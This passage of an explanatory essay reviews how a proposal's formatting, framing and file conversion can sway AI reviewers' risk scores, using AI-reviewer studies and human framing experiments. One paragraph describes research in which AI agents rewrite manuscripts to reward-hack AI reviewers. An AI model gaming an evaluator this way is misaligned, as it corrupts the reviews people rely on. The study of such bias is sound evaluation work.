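# How the formatting of a proposal shapes an AI reviewer's risk judgments

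## What an AI reviewer reads and what counts as presentation

An AI reviewer is a language model used to assess a proposal and return a score, a verdict or comments. Conferences now use AI reviewers on research papers, and researchers have tried them on grant applications. Psychologists have shown since the early 1980s that people choose differently when the same odds are worded differently. The similar worry about AI reviewers is that a proposal's layout might improve its risk score without making the proposed work any less dangerous. Much of the research on bias concerns AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers from other models or from people. These judges tend to favor well-styled answers.

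An AI reviewer usually receives the document, some instructions and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what each score means. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, print a prompt of the simplest kind. The model takes the role of an experienced conference reviewer, reads a title and abstract, and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1–2 means strong reject and 9–10 strong accept. The criteria are novelty, technical quality, "clarity and presentation", and significance. The model must write two or three sentences of reasoning before the score, in a fixed format that a program can read.

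Grant review requires more material. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) gave their baseline model a task description, the official guidelines of the UK's national research funder, the funding call and the complete proposal. This input often exceeded 30,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The model returned a score from 1 to 6 and comments justifying it.

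Some systems return no score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI reviewer that the AAAI conference ran on 22,977 papers. The system worked through five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Authors and committee members received only comments, with no recommendation. Any effect of presentation on such a system would be in which problems the comments raise and how severely, which is much harder to measure than a change in a score.

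### How a page reaches the model

Software has to convert a file before a model can take it in, mainly by extracting the text or turning each page into an image. For PDFs, the model companies mostly use both. OpenAI's *File inputs* and Anthropic's *PDF support* describe sending extracted text together with page images, and Google's *Document understanding* describes reading PDFs with the model's own vision. OpenAI's software extracts only the text from Word files, leaving out embedded charts and images, and Google warns that its models see anything other than a PDF as plain text, without charts or formatting. One way of reaching Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud service provides only the text unless the developer turns on citations. So whether an AI reviewer sees a chart can depend on the file type or on a setting that appears unrelated to charts.

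Bold type can survive text extraction because many converters write Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks bold words with asterisks. Markdown has no notation for color. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) tested how losing color affects what a model can report about a document. Using 76 real policy documents in Word format, they asked a model to list the requirements that the author had singled out, defined as those in red type or with a highlight. They scored the lists by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that rewards finding the right items and penalizes wrong ones. The model scored 0.690 with a converter that kept color as explicit tags, 0.150 with docling, a widely used converter, and 0.075 with plain text. With docling, the model also guessed, flagging unmarked requirements about four times as often. Of the 6,462 documents the team scanned,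 32.8% had red type or a highlight somewhere, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that states an obligation.

Zhao and colleagues also found that deleting the bold markers had no measurable effect, and they suggest that writers use bold too freely for it to single anything out. That may be right, but the test could not have favored bold, because the correct answers were by definition the red and highlighted passages. The result is therefore poor evidence that models ignore bold type in general.

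Thorne and colleagues also used docling, then cleaned the output by hand. They kept bold and headings, and rebuilt timeline images as text tables with shaded cells. The red color of a warning would presumably not have reached their reviewer. Converters can also lose marks that reverse the meaning of a passage. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether converters preserve strikethrough, superscripts, bold and hyperlinks, because a crossed-out figure looks current if the strikethrough is lost. It also tests tables, where one shifted header attaches a number to the wrong column.

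Page images keep color, bold and position, but models often read text less well in images than as plain text. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 1,500 questions as text and as images of text. With images, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 80.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and from 69.5% to 57.8% for GPT-5.2. In preliminary runs on two small open models, 9-point type gave the worst results. An appendix in small print may therefore be harder for a model to read, apart from any effect of being at the back.

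Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, had four models score papers from a 2025 language-technology conference as plain text, Markdown and JSON (a structured data format), and also as page images for the two models that accept them. The format made little difference for three models, but the fourth, gpt-oss-120b, gave clearly higher scores to JSON. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that adding the figures to the text raised one model's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and another's by 0.1 to 0.2. Figures can carry information that the text lacks, so these increases can't be attributed to presentation alone.

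### Layout, salience and framing

Presentation is everything about a document that can change while the facts it reports stay the same. It includes layout, salience and framing. Layout covers order, headings, lists, tables, charts and typography. Salience is how strongly a piece of information stands out. Framing is the choice between equivalent descriptions, such as "80% succeed" and "20% fail". Substance is what the authors propose, what they tested, and what they found.

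In a hypothetical case, a company proposes new software for a hospital, and the software failed in 3 of 100 trials. Version A of the proposal opens with "97% ran without fault" and describes the failures in an appendix. Version B opens with a table of the three failures.

Version B differs from Version A in layout (the failures move from the back to the front and from prose into a table), framing (the headline reports failures instead of successes), and salience (a different fact stands out). If an AI reviewer gives Version B a higher risk score, there is no way to tell which change caused it. A better experiment would change one thing at a time, either by opening Version A with "3% had a fault" and leaving the rest as it is, or by keeping its opening sentence and moving the appendix to page one. Even then, salience can't be fully separated because it depends partly on layout and framing.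 A table at the top and the word "fault" both draw attention to failure.

It is harder to tell whether two versions report the same facts. Suppose the table in Version B gives the cause of each failure and the appendix in Version A only counts them. Then Version B contains more evidence, and a reviewer can reasonably score the two differently. Version B also contains more evidence if Version A omits the number of trials and says only that "97% ran without fault". That figure could describe three failures in 100 trials or thirty in 1,000. At the usual 95% confidence, three in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, while thirty in 1,000 narrows the range to between 2% and a little over 4%.

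Two versions that have the same content on the author's screen can also end up with different content when they are prepared for the model. In one of the set-ups that Huang and Zhou tested, the model reads only a paper's title and abstract, which would leave out Version A's description of the failures. In the pipeline of *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), the researchers cleaned each extracted paper by hand to remove junk text from formulae, images and tables, so little of Version B's table might remain if it was extracted badly. A difference in scores would then reflect missing information and would not show whether presentation sways the model. Anyone running this comparison needs to check the text the model received, not just the author's file.

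Strict equivalence is feasible for short texts, but for whole papers researchers settle for content-preserving rewrites, which change wording and emphasis but are meant to keep the methods, data and findings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two AI agents rewrite complete manuscripts under instructions to preserve methods, settings, reported values and findings. A program then checked that citations, cross-references, code and other structural elements were intact. It did not check the meaning of each sentence, so it could miss some changes in meaning.

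Li and colleagues also concede that clarity legitimately matters to a reviewer, and Huang and Zhou even include it in their rubric. A proposal that buries its failures arguably deserves a lower overall grade than one that leads with them, and a writer's framing can be evidence of what the writer believes. But neither clarity nor framing changes how often the software fails, so the demand for equal treatment is strongest for the risk score and considerably weaker for an overall grade that includes marks for writing.

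### The test of invariance

Write *r*(*x*) for the risk score that a reviewer gives to text *x*. The score can vary when the model gets the identical text again, so the test concerns averages. For equivalent versions *x* and *x′*, it requires

E[*r*(*x*)] = E[*r*(*x′*)],

where E stands for the average over many repeated readings. To look for violations, researchers collect pairs of versions and calculate two things.

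The signed shift is the mean of *r*(*x′*) − *r*(*x*) over all pairs. With Version A as *x* and Version B as *x′*, a positive shift means leading with the failures makes proposals look riskier. The rate of changed verdicts is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different recommendations. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, let models answer yes, no or uncertain. They count any difference between the two answers as a category change, and separately count a flip between yes and no as a direct reversal.

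Either measure can miss what the other catches. Here are six made-up proposals, each in both versions, with risk on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Proposal | Risk, Version A | Risk, Version B | Difference | Verdict, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | yes to uncertain |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | yes to uncertain |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | uncertain to yes |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | uncertain to yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes to yes |
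| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | no to no |

The differences add up to zero, so the signed shift is zero, but the verdicts on the first four of the six proposals changed. Someone who looked only at the average would miss these changes and call the reviewer unbiased. The reverse can also happen. If all six scores had risen from 1 to 2 and every verdict had stayed at yes, the signed shift would be one point and the rate of changed verdicts would be zero.

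A similar cancellation occurs in real data. Lu compared first drafts with final versions of the same papers and found almost no difference in average scores. The final versions had better content but also carried the authors' names. gpt-oss-120b gave drafts an average score of 3.66 and final versions 3.70, or 3.78 with the names removed. Revision therefore raised the average by 0.12, and the names lowered it by 0.08.

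Neither measure means much without the repeat baseline, which is how often a model's answer changes when it gets the identical text again. The four changed verdicts in the table could be an effect of presentation, or the reviewer could be so inconsistent that a second reading of Version A would also have changed four verdicts. Zhang and colleagues ran three models repeatedly at the setting that minimizes randomness, and repeats of the same text still disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons. Across the two wordings, the rate was 34.32%. The evidence for an effect is the difference between the two rates.

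The signed shift needs the same comparison, for a slightly different reason. Random variation in scores averages out over many pairs, but over a few it can look like bias. If a reviewer's score for a fixed text has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the mean difference over six pairs has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(2/6), or about 0.4 points, even when presentation has no effect. Over 100 pairs, that drops to about 0.1. AI reviewers' scores do vary between runs. When Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, score the same set of papers three times, the intraclass correlation was 0.417, meaning that differences between papers accounted for only about 42% of the variation in scores.

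### Why risk scores are hard to check

A reviewer that gives every proposal a 7 passes the test of invariance perfectly but is useless. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found a similar pattern in practice. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear accepts 6.8, while both models, reading text only, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. A small shift in score between versions of a proposal is reassuring only if the same reviewer also responds when the substance changes.

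In many fields, we can check a model's answers against the correct one. If a model solves an arithmetic problem in one wording and fails in another, we know which response was wrong. We can rarely check risk judgments this way, because the outcome is uncertain when the reviewer gives the score and often tells us little afterwards. If the hospital installs the software and nothing goes wrong for a year, that does not show that a risk score of 2 was right and a 4 wrong, because risky software can also run for a year without failing. The right verdict also depends on what a failure would do to patients, how the old software performs, and how much risk the hospital is willing to bear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their own test cases have no single correct recommendation, because the cases do not fully describe what the decision-maker values.

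Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for a correct answer. For papers submitted in 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Huang and Zhou estimate an intraclass correlation of 0.327 for a single human reviewer's score and 0.663 for the average score from a paper's roughly four reviewers. Comparing two versions of a proposal does not require a correct answer. If the hospital software consistently gets a 2 in Version A and a 4 in Version B, at least one score is wrong, though the comparison cannot show which.

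## Experiments with the public on numbers, words and pictures

Psychologists and health researchers have long run this kind of comparison on people, usually by giving each version to a different group. Their results suggest predictions about AI reviewers, some much better supported than others.

### Two kinds of framing

In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose Program A.

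Another group chose between the same two programs with the outcomes worded as deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Most of this group took the gamble. Yet saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and the gamble saves 200 on average under either wording.

Psychologists have used this result to support prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. The theory holds that people avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and seek it when they see them as losses. Tversky and Kahneman also argued that a rational decision-maker must give the same answer to equivalent descriptions of a problem. The test of invariance applies that requirement to risk scores.

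The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which describes a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble in terms of gains or losses. Attribute framing describes one property of a single option in positive or negative terms, and people usually prefer the option when the description is positive. They rate beef more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* describes the example closest to proposal review, a 1989 study in which people gave a research and development team more money when they read its success rate than when they read its failure rate.

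Negative wording can make a reviewer less favourable to a proposal under one kind of framing and more favourable under the other. Under attribute framing, "3% had a fault" should make the hospital software look worse than "97% ran without fault". But suppose ransomware locks 600 of the hospital's patient records. The usual method will recover 200 of them for certain, and a company proposes a new tool with a one-in-three chance of recovering all 600 and a two-in-three chance of recovering none. People should tend to stay with the usual method if the proposal describes it as recovering 200 records, but to choose the riskier new tool if the proposal describes the usual method as losing 400.

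The direction of the effect of loss wording depends on whether the model is rating one plan or choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble. Reviewers mostly rate one plan at a time, so attribute framing should matter more often.

### What health researchers have tested

The broadest evidence on presentation comes from health communication. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 161 articles in which patients or other lay readers looked at a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect. It is part of the Making Numbers Meaningful project and covers research published through 2020.

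A panel scored the credibility of each of the 466 findings and then graded the evidence for each effect. "Strong" requires at least two credible findings that agree. "Moderate" allows a mix of effects in one direction and null results, and "weak" needs only one good finding. The grades measure how sure we can be about an effect, not how large it is, and a finding of no effect can be graded strong.

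People see a risk as larger when it is written as "1 in X", such as "1 in 20", than when it is written as "5%" or "5 in 100". Of 22 findings, 16 showed this. Switching between "5%" and "5 in 100" makes no clear difference. So for the hospital software, "1 in 33" should sound worse than "3%", but "3 in 100" should not.

The evidence that attribute framing changes probability judgments is more consistent for good outcomes than for bad ones. In all eleven findings about good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people judged success more likely when they read the success rate than when they read the failure rate. Only four of eight findings about bad outcomes showed that people judged the harm more likely when they read the chance of it happening than when they read the chance of it not happening. These results give more reason to expect framing to change an AI reviewer's estimates of a proposal's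 benefits than estimates of its dangers. The evidence that framing changes people's intentions is strong for both kinds of outcome. For example, people say they are less willing to take a treatment when they read how many patients suffer side effects than when they read how many do not.

The evidence on anecdotes is graded moderate. In three of four findings, people thought a harm was more likely when the statistic came with stories about people who had suffered it. The table of failures in Version B of the hospital proposal might have a similar effect if each row describes what happened to a patient.

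In one good experiment, people worried more about a drug's side effects when they read about its benefits first. If the same were true of proposals, moving the failures to the front could make a reviewer less concerned about them. One experiment is weak evidence for this, though, and the effect on worry disappeared when the researchers added the chances of other events for comparison.

Weak evidence suggests that moving the same rates from prose into a table does not change how likely people think a side effect is. Adding the chances of unrelated events, such as a car accident, usually made no difference either. Extra decimal places made a risk seem larger in one experiment, and another result was that people trusted a percentage less when it had two or more decimals.

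One experiment found that people saw their risk of disease as lower when the text also explained what they could do to reduce it. In a proposal, a section on safeguards is part of the proposed work and may give a reviewer good reason to lower the risk score, so the effect would not be purely one of presentation.

There is less evidence on how people act on these perceptions. Ancker and colleagues found 282 findings on perceived probability or worry but only 67 on behavior or intentions, and most of those relied on self-reports. Their abstract lists only three formats with moderate or strong evidence that they influence behavior or intentions: "1 in X", anecdotes, and gain or loss framing. One of their tables adds verbal terms, which had more impact than numbers in eight of ten findings.

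An AI reviewer's risk score resembles a person's perceived probability, and its verdict resembles a decision. If AI reviewers behave like people, presentation should shift their scores more reliably than their verdicts. Framing is the most likely exception, because it also changes people's intentions.

### Words in place of numbers

Many proposals describe a risk as "rare" or "unlikely" without giving a number. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomized trials in which people read a leaflet about a drug. Some leaflets gave the frequency of a side effect as a number, and others used the term that the European Commission had recommended for that frequency in 1998. People then estimated the chance of the side effect. On average, those who read the word gave much higher estimates:

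| Term | Commission's definition | Extra estimated risk with the word, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 31.5 |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 35.4 |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 11.2 |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10.1 |

People who read numbers also tended to overestimate the risk of side effects. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of them gave the figure they had just read. They were still more willing to take the drug than people who read words. For "common" side effects, the difference was 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, mostly with imaginary prescriptions.

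The participants who read words may not have made a mistake. Someone who has never seen the Commission's definitions has no reason to think that "common" means 3%, and in ordinary English it doesn't. The word and the number are equivalent only under a convention that most readers don't know. These trials are therefore better evidence that the convention fails than that people respond irrationally to equivalent descriptions.

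Under the Commission's scheme, the hospital software's 3% fault rate is "common", which would probably alarm a reviewer. The company would no doubt prefer "rare", but a reviewer could take even that to mean more than 3%. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in a general practice where people took "rarely" to mean 7.5% on average and "almost never" to mean 9.9%.

With words other than the Commission's terms, it is harder to predict whether perceived risk will rise or fall. Ancker and colleagues give a strong grade to the claim that words and numbers produce different perceptions, but warn that the direction of the difference may depend on the term. In one of their findings, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. A vague word could therefore make a very risky proposal seem safer and a fairly safe one seem riskier.

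### Charts that show only the people harmed

In charts of risk, researchers call the people harmed the foreground and everyone at risk the background. Foreground-only charts, which leave out the background, tend to make small risks look bigger, and researchers have run a series of experiments to find out why.

The first experiments in the series were about toothpaste. In Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), *Foreground:background salience*, students read that 30 out of 5,000 users of a standard toothpaste, priced at $2.29, would develop serious gum disease. An improved version would cut the number to 15 out of 5,000, and the students said how much they would pay for it. Earlier work had found that people offered more when they saw the 30 and the 15 as rows of stick figures or asterisks than when they saw them as numerals.

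Stone and colleagues suspected that the pictures drew attention to the people harmed, while the 5,000 remained a number in the text. If so, a chart that also showed the 5,000 should remove the effect. In their first experiment, with 268 students in the analysis, the average offer was $3.39 with numerals, $3.60 with asterisks and $2.99 with pie charts, which showed both the people harmed and the 5,000. The difference between asterisks and numerals was only marginally significant, but the pie charts clearly lowered the offers.

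The pie charts had a flaw. The slices for 30 and 15 people were so thin that the students could not read the numbers from them, and may simply have misjudged the risk. So in a second experiment, with 414 students, the researchers used bars with the numbers printed on them:

| Display | Average offer | Extra over the $2.29 standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | $3.23 | $0.94 |
| Bars for the people harmed | $3.94 | $1.65 |
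| Bars for the people harmed and everyone at risk | $3.12 | $0.83 |

A chart showing only the people harmed raised the premium for the same reduction in risk by about three quarters. The increase disappeared when the chart showed everyone at risk as well. The students also rated the reduction as larger when they saw only the people harmed, which suggests that the chart changed how they saw the risk and not just how much they cared about it.

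The researchers called this foreground-background salience but acknowledged that they had never tested salience directly. The stacked bars made the 5,000 stand out, but they also made it easy to see 30 as a tiny part of 5,000, and either effect could explain the result.

Stone, Reeder and colleagues (2018), in *Salience Versus Proportional Reasoning*, tested the two explanations against each other. They first used color and bold type to make the number of people at risk stand out. If salience were the cause, this should have made participants less averse to the risk, but it didn't. In a second experiment, they independently varied whether the people harmed and everyone at risk were shown as a picture or a number. Participants saw the risk as smaller when both were pictures or both were numbers, presumably because it is easier to form a proportion from two quantities in the same format. Picturing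 everyone at risk also had some effect of its own, so salience may still play a part.

The two explanations lead to different advice for an author who thinks a reviewer is overreacting to three failures. If salience matters most, putting "100 trials" in bold should help. If proportional reasoning matters most, bold type will do little, and the author should show the failures and the trials side by side in the same form. Version B might make proportional reasoning harder, because its table lists three failures but the 100 trials appear in a sentence elsewhere. The experiments used charts, so applying their results to tables is a guess.

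The effect also depends on the size of the risk. Okan, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Probability Size Matters*, told 1,810 people about an invented disease and showed them charts in which between 1 and 400 out of 1,000 people caught it. The average perceived risk was 3.76 on a seven-point scale when the chart showed only the sick people, and 2.86 when it showed all 1,000. The gap mostly shrank as the risk grew but remained at 40%. The effect on risk aversion, which included recommending a vaccine and funding research, was significant only for risks of 0.1% and 1%.

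A second experiment, with 1,931 people and two vaccines, gave a similar result. The display changed perceived risk by 0.84 points but willingness to get, pay for or recommend a vaccine by only 0.23, also on a seven-point scale. The effect on willingness disappeared for risks of 20% or more, and was small or absent at every risk level when the vaccine cut the risk by only a fifth.

This fits either explanation. If 400 out of 1,000 people get sick, the risk is large, and hiding the other 600 doesn't exaggerate it much. The pattern also gives a check on AI reviewers. A model that responds as people do should overreact to a list of failures when the failure rate is 3%, and much less when it is 30%. If it overreacts just as much at both rates, the cause is probably something else.

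There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect in AI reviewers. First, Okan and colleagues removed the chart before asking their questions, so people had to answer from memory, whereas a model normally has the whole document in its input while it writes the score. Second, careful reading may weaken the effect. In *Foreground-background salience effect in traffic risk communication*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2014) showed people pie charts of accident rates on two roads. Among those told to read carefully and remember the exact rates, the format made no significant difference to which road they preferred. But the analysis included only 76 people, and the effect just missed significance even in the group without this instruction, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

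### When it is reasonable to respond to a frame

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, dispute the assumption behind this work that a reader who responds to wording has made a mistake. A speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey information, because speakers do not choose their words at random. Sher and McKenzie argue that frames should have to produce the same decision only if they are information equivalent, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

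Their experiments show that speakers choose frames systematically. In one experiment from *Framing Effects and Rationality*, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of people reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. In another experiment, people described a research team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to report its success rate if they had read that the team was brilliant than if they had read it was incompetent, although the rate was the same.

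A listener can draw inferences from such habits. Suppose that half of all hospital software fails more often than normal for its type. Suppose also that independent auditors write "3% had a fault" in 60% of their reports on the worse half and 20% of their reports on the better half, and otherwise write "97% ran without fault". By Bayes' rule, the chance that a product with the "fault" wording belongs to the worse half is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The chance is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%, for a product with the "ran without fault" wording. A reviewer who doesn't know the normal failure rate would therefore be right to treat the two reports differently.

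More recent work supports the idea that framing effects depend on this kind of inference. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which imply that boys set the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 people, those better at inferring implied meanings were more likely to be swayed by the word order. If AI reviewers work similarly, a model that understands language better might respond more to framing.

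The objection is less settled for risky-choice framing. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the disease programs in their own choice of terms, 81% of those who preferred the sure option described that option by the lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure option therefore reveals something about the speaker's preference. But most people described the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome, which the standard problem does not do, and Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leakage explains the classic result.

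The objection is much weaker when the speaker is a proposal's author. A company that wants approval will probably write "97% ran without fault" whether its software is better or worse than normal. If it does so equally often in both cases, the reviewer learns nothing from the wording, and the chance that the software is in the worse half stays at 50%. People seem to understand this. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one sent a description and the other guessed what lay behind it. When their interests matched, the senders chose informative frames and the guessers used them. When their interests conflicted, the senders' choices were no longer informative, and the guessers no longer drew different conclusions from them.

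The inference also fails if an application form dictates the wording, since the author didn't choose it. It adds little if the reviewer already knows the normal failure rate. It works best for a neutral source, such as an outside auditor. An applicant's decision to volunteer the failure rate is harder to interpret, because the applicant could be honest or could have failures too prominent to play down.

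This also matters for experiments on AI reviewers. When a researcher swaps the wording of a proposal, the model isn't told that no author chose it. If the model changes its score, it may be making a reasonable inference from what looks like an author's choice of words. A cleaner experiment would state the normal failure rate in both versions, or tell the model that a form required the wording.

### Predictions for an AI reviewer

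The table lists the effects to expect if AI reviewers respond as people do. Most of the evidence comes from lay readers judging health risks. The clinicians who judged the risk of violence are closer to professional reviewers. Researchers have since given versions of the disease problem to language models.

The grades come from Ancker and colleagues unless otherwise noted in the table. Two of the strong grades, for foreground-only charts and for "1 in X" formats, seem like they should be moderate under the review's own rules. Only five of the ten findings on foreground-only charts clearly showed higher perceived probability, and the "1 in X" findings were also mixed.

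| Change in presentation | Expected direction | Strength of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate instead of success rate, for one plan | Benefits look less likely, harms more likely; less support for the plan | Strong for benefits and for intentions; moderate for perceived harm |
| Loss wording instead of gain wording, for a sure outcome against a gamble | More willingness to gamble | Robust according to Sher and McKenzie; not graded |
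| "1 in 33" instead of "3%" | Higher perceived risk | Strong for perception; moderate for intentions |
| "3 in 100" instead of "3%" | No change in perceived risk | Strong |
| "Common" or "rare", as the European Commission defined them, instead of a number | Higher perceived risk | Strong |
| Other verbal terms instead of a number | A change, but the direction depends on the term | Strong |
| Chart of only the people harmed, instead of a chart of everyone at risk | Higher perceived risk, mainly when the risk is small; less effect on decisions | Strong for perception |
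| Stories about failures added to the failure rate | Higher perceived risk | Moderate |
| Benefits before harms | More concern about the harms | Weak |
| Rates in a table instead of prose | No change in perceived risk | Weak |
| Bold or color on the number at risk | No change in perceived risk | Weak |

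## Evidence from professional risk assessors

An AI reviewer does work that a professional would otherwise do. Experiments with the public would therefore be a poor guide to AI reviewers if training and experience protected people from the effects of presentation. Researchers have tested forensic clinicians, car mechanics and grant reviewers, and experience seems to have protected them less than one might hope.

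### "20 out of 100" and "20%"

Forensic psychiatrists and psychologists often have to judge whether a patient will hurt someone after leaving hospital. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) reports several studies of how they do it, including a survey mailed to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, of whom 409 replied. Clinicians saw a much higher risk when they read a patient's chance of violence as a frequency ("20 out of 100") than as a probability ("20%"). According to Slovic's later accounts, 41% refused to discharge a patient after reading that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused after reading that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one.

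The clinicians' reaction is surprising because the same switch made no clear difference to the public in the health research. Slovic and colleagues attribute it to frightening images. In their view, "20 out of 100" makes a reader picture twenty violent people, while "20%" stays abstract. The health research mostly dealt with outcomes such as side effects, which may be harder to picture than an assault. It also mainly asked how likely people thought an outcome was, whereas clinicians rating a patient's risk may also consider how severe the harm would be.

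If frequencies make assessors more cautious because they evoke images of violence, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Communicating Violence Risk* with 226 experienced clinical psychologists with a professional interest in forensic work. As in the original result, the frequency format led to more cautious decisions, and so did the vivid description, but both effects appeared only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

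Nothing in the idea about images limits it to forensic facilities, so I would want to see that division replicated before relying on it. Still, the division is hard to reconcile with the view that experience protects people from format effects, because the psychologists who responded to the format were presumably those who dealt with violent patients most often.

These results complicate the prediction that AI reviewers will give "3 in 100" and "3%" the same score. The prediction may fail for harms that are easy to picture, such as an attack. A language model might have learned the human pattern from its training text, or it might lack whatever makes the image frightening. We can't determine which from experiments on people.

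### The scale on the answer form

The form on which a professional records a judgment can also change the judgment. The clearest figures come from *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (Slovic and Monahan, 1995), in which 137 forensic clinicians read short descriptions of eight invented patients. Half of the clinicians had practiced for at least 12 years. For each patient, the clinicians marked the chance that the patient would harm someone in the next three years, then said whether they would call the patient dangerous and whether they would use coercion if the patient refused to enter a hospital.

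About half of the clinicians marked the chance on a scale from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. The others used a scale with finer steps for small probabilities. It began with "less than 1 chance in 1,000", continued through 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, then rose in five-point steps to 40% and ended with "greater than 40%".

| Judgment | Scale in steps of ten | Scale with finer small steps |
|---|---|---|
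| Average chance of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Patients called dangerous | 33% | 33% |
| Patients the clinician would coerce | 35% | 35% |

The finer scale cut the average estimate by more than half but didn't change the decisions. It also barely changed the order of the patients, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two scales' average estimates for the eight cases. Slovic and Monahan think the clinicians treated the scale as a row of boxes and marked a worrying patient well along the row, whatever number was printed there. Clinicians who gave a patient a 20% chance called that patient dangerous 2% of the time when using the coarse scale and 53% of the time when using the finer one.

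The two scales differed at the top as well as at the bottom, which makes the cause less certain. The highest option on the finer scale was "greater than 40%", so a clinician using it could not write 60%. Slovic and Monahan allowed for this by counting every such answer as 70%. The missing numbers can't explain the whole difference, because only 9% of the answers on the finer scale were in the top box, while 45% of those on the coarse scale were 50% or higher. But the clinicians may still have been reacting to the shorter range and not to the extra small steps.

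The same experiment on 191 members of the public, most of them students, offers some evidence that experience keeps decisions stable. Their average estimate fell from 44% with the coarse scale to 12% with the finer one. The share of patients they called dangerous also fell, from 37.0% to 30.5%, as did the share they would coerce, from 48.6% to 40.4%. The clinicians' estimates changed almost as much, but their decisions held steady.

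In the 2000 studies, Slovic and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the response scale by using summaries of real cases instead of invented ones, asking some clinicians for frequencies instead of probabilities, and teaching some of them how to make such judgments. The finer scale still lowered the estimates. Clinicians also gave lower estimates on frequency scales than on probability scales, but they judged a patient to be riskier when the same estimate was expressed as a frequency.

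Changing the question can have an even larger effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the results of an experiment in which four groups judged how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who had a heart attack would die, and its typical answer was about 13,000. Another estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and its typical answer converts to 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250.

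An AI reviewer's scale is part of its instructions, not part of the proposal. These effects therefore don't violate the test of invariance, which compares two documents under the same instructions, but they do make absolute scores hard to interpret. If AI reviewers behave like the clinicians, a "20% risk" from one form can't be compared with a "20% risk" from another, although each form might rank the same proposals in the same order. Later experiments on grant proposals show that rubric wording does change AI scores.

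The clinicians' response to the two scales fits the prediction that presentation changes scores more reliably than it changes decisions. But the share who refused to discharge the patient nearly doubled when they read the risk as "20 out of 100", which does not fit that prediction.

### Risks left off the list

Engineers often analyze a hazard by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. A list of risks in a proposal does a similar job. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete.

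The full tree divided the reasons a car might not start into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree missing three of the named branches. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the amount that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches.

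| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
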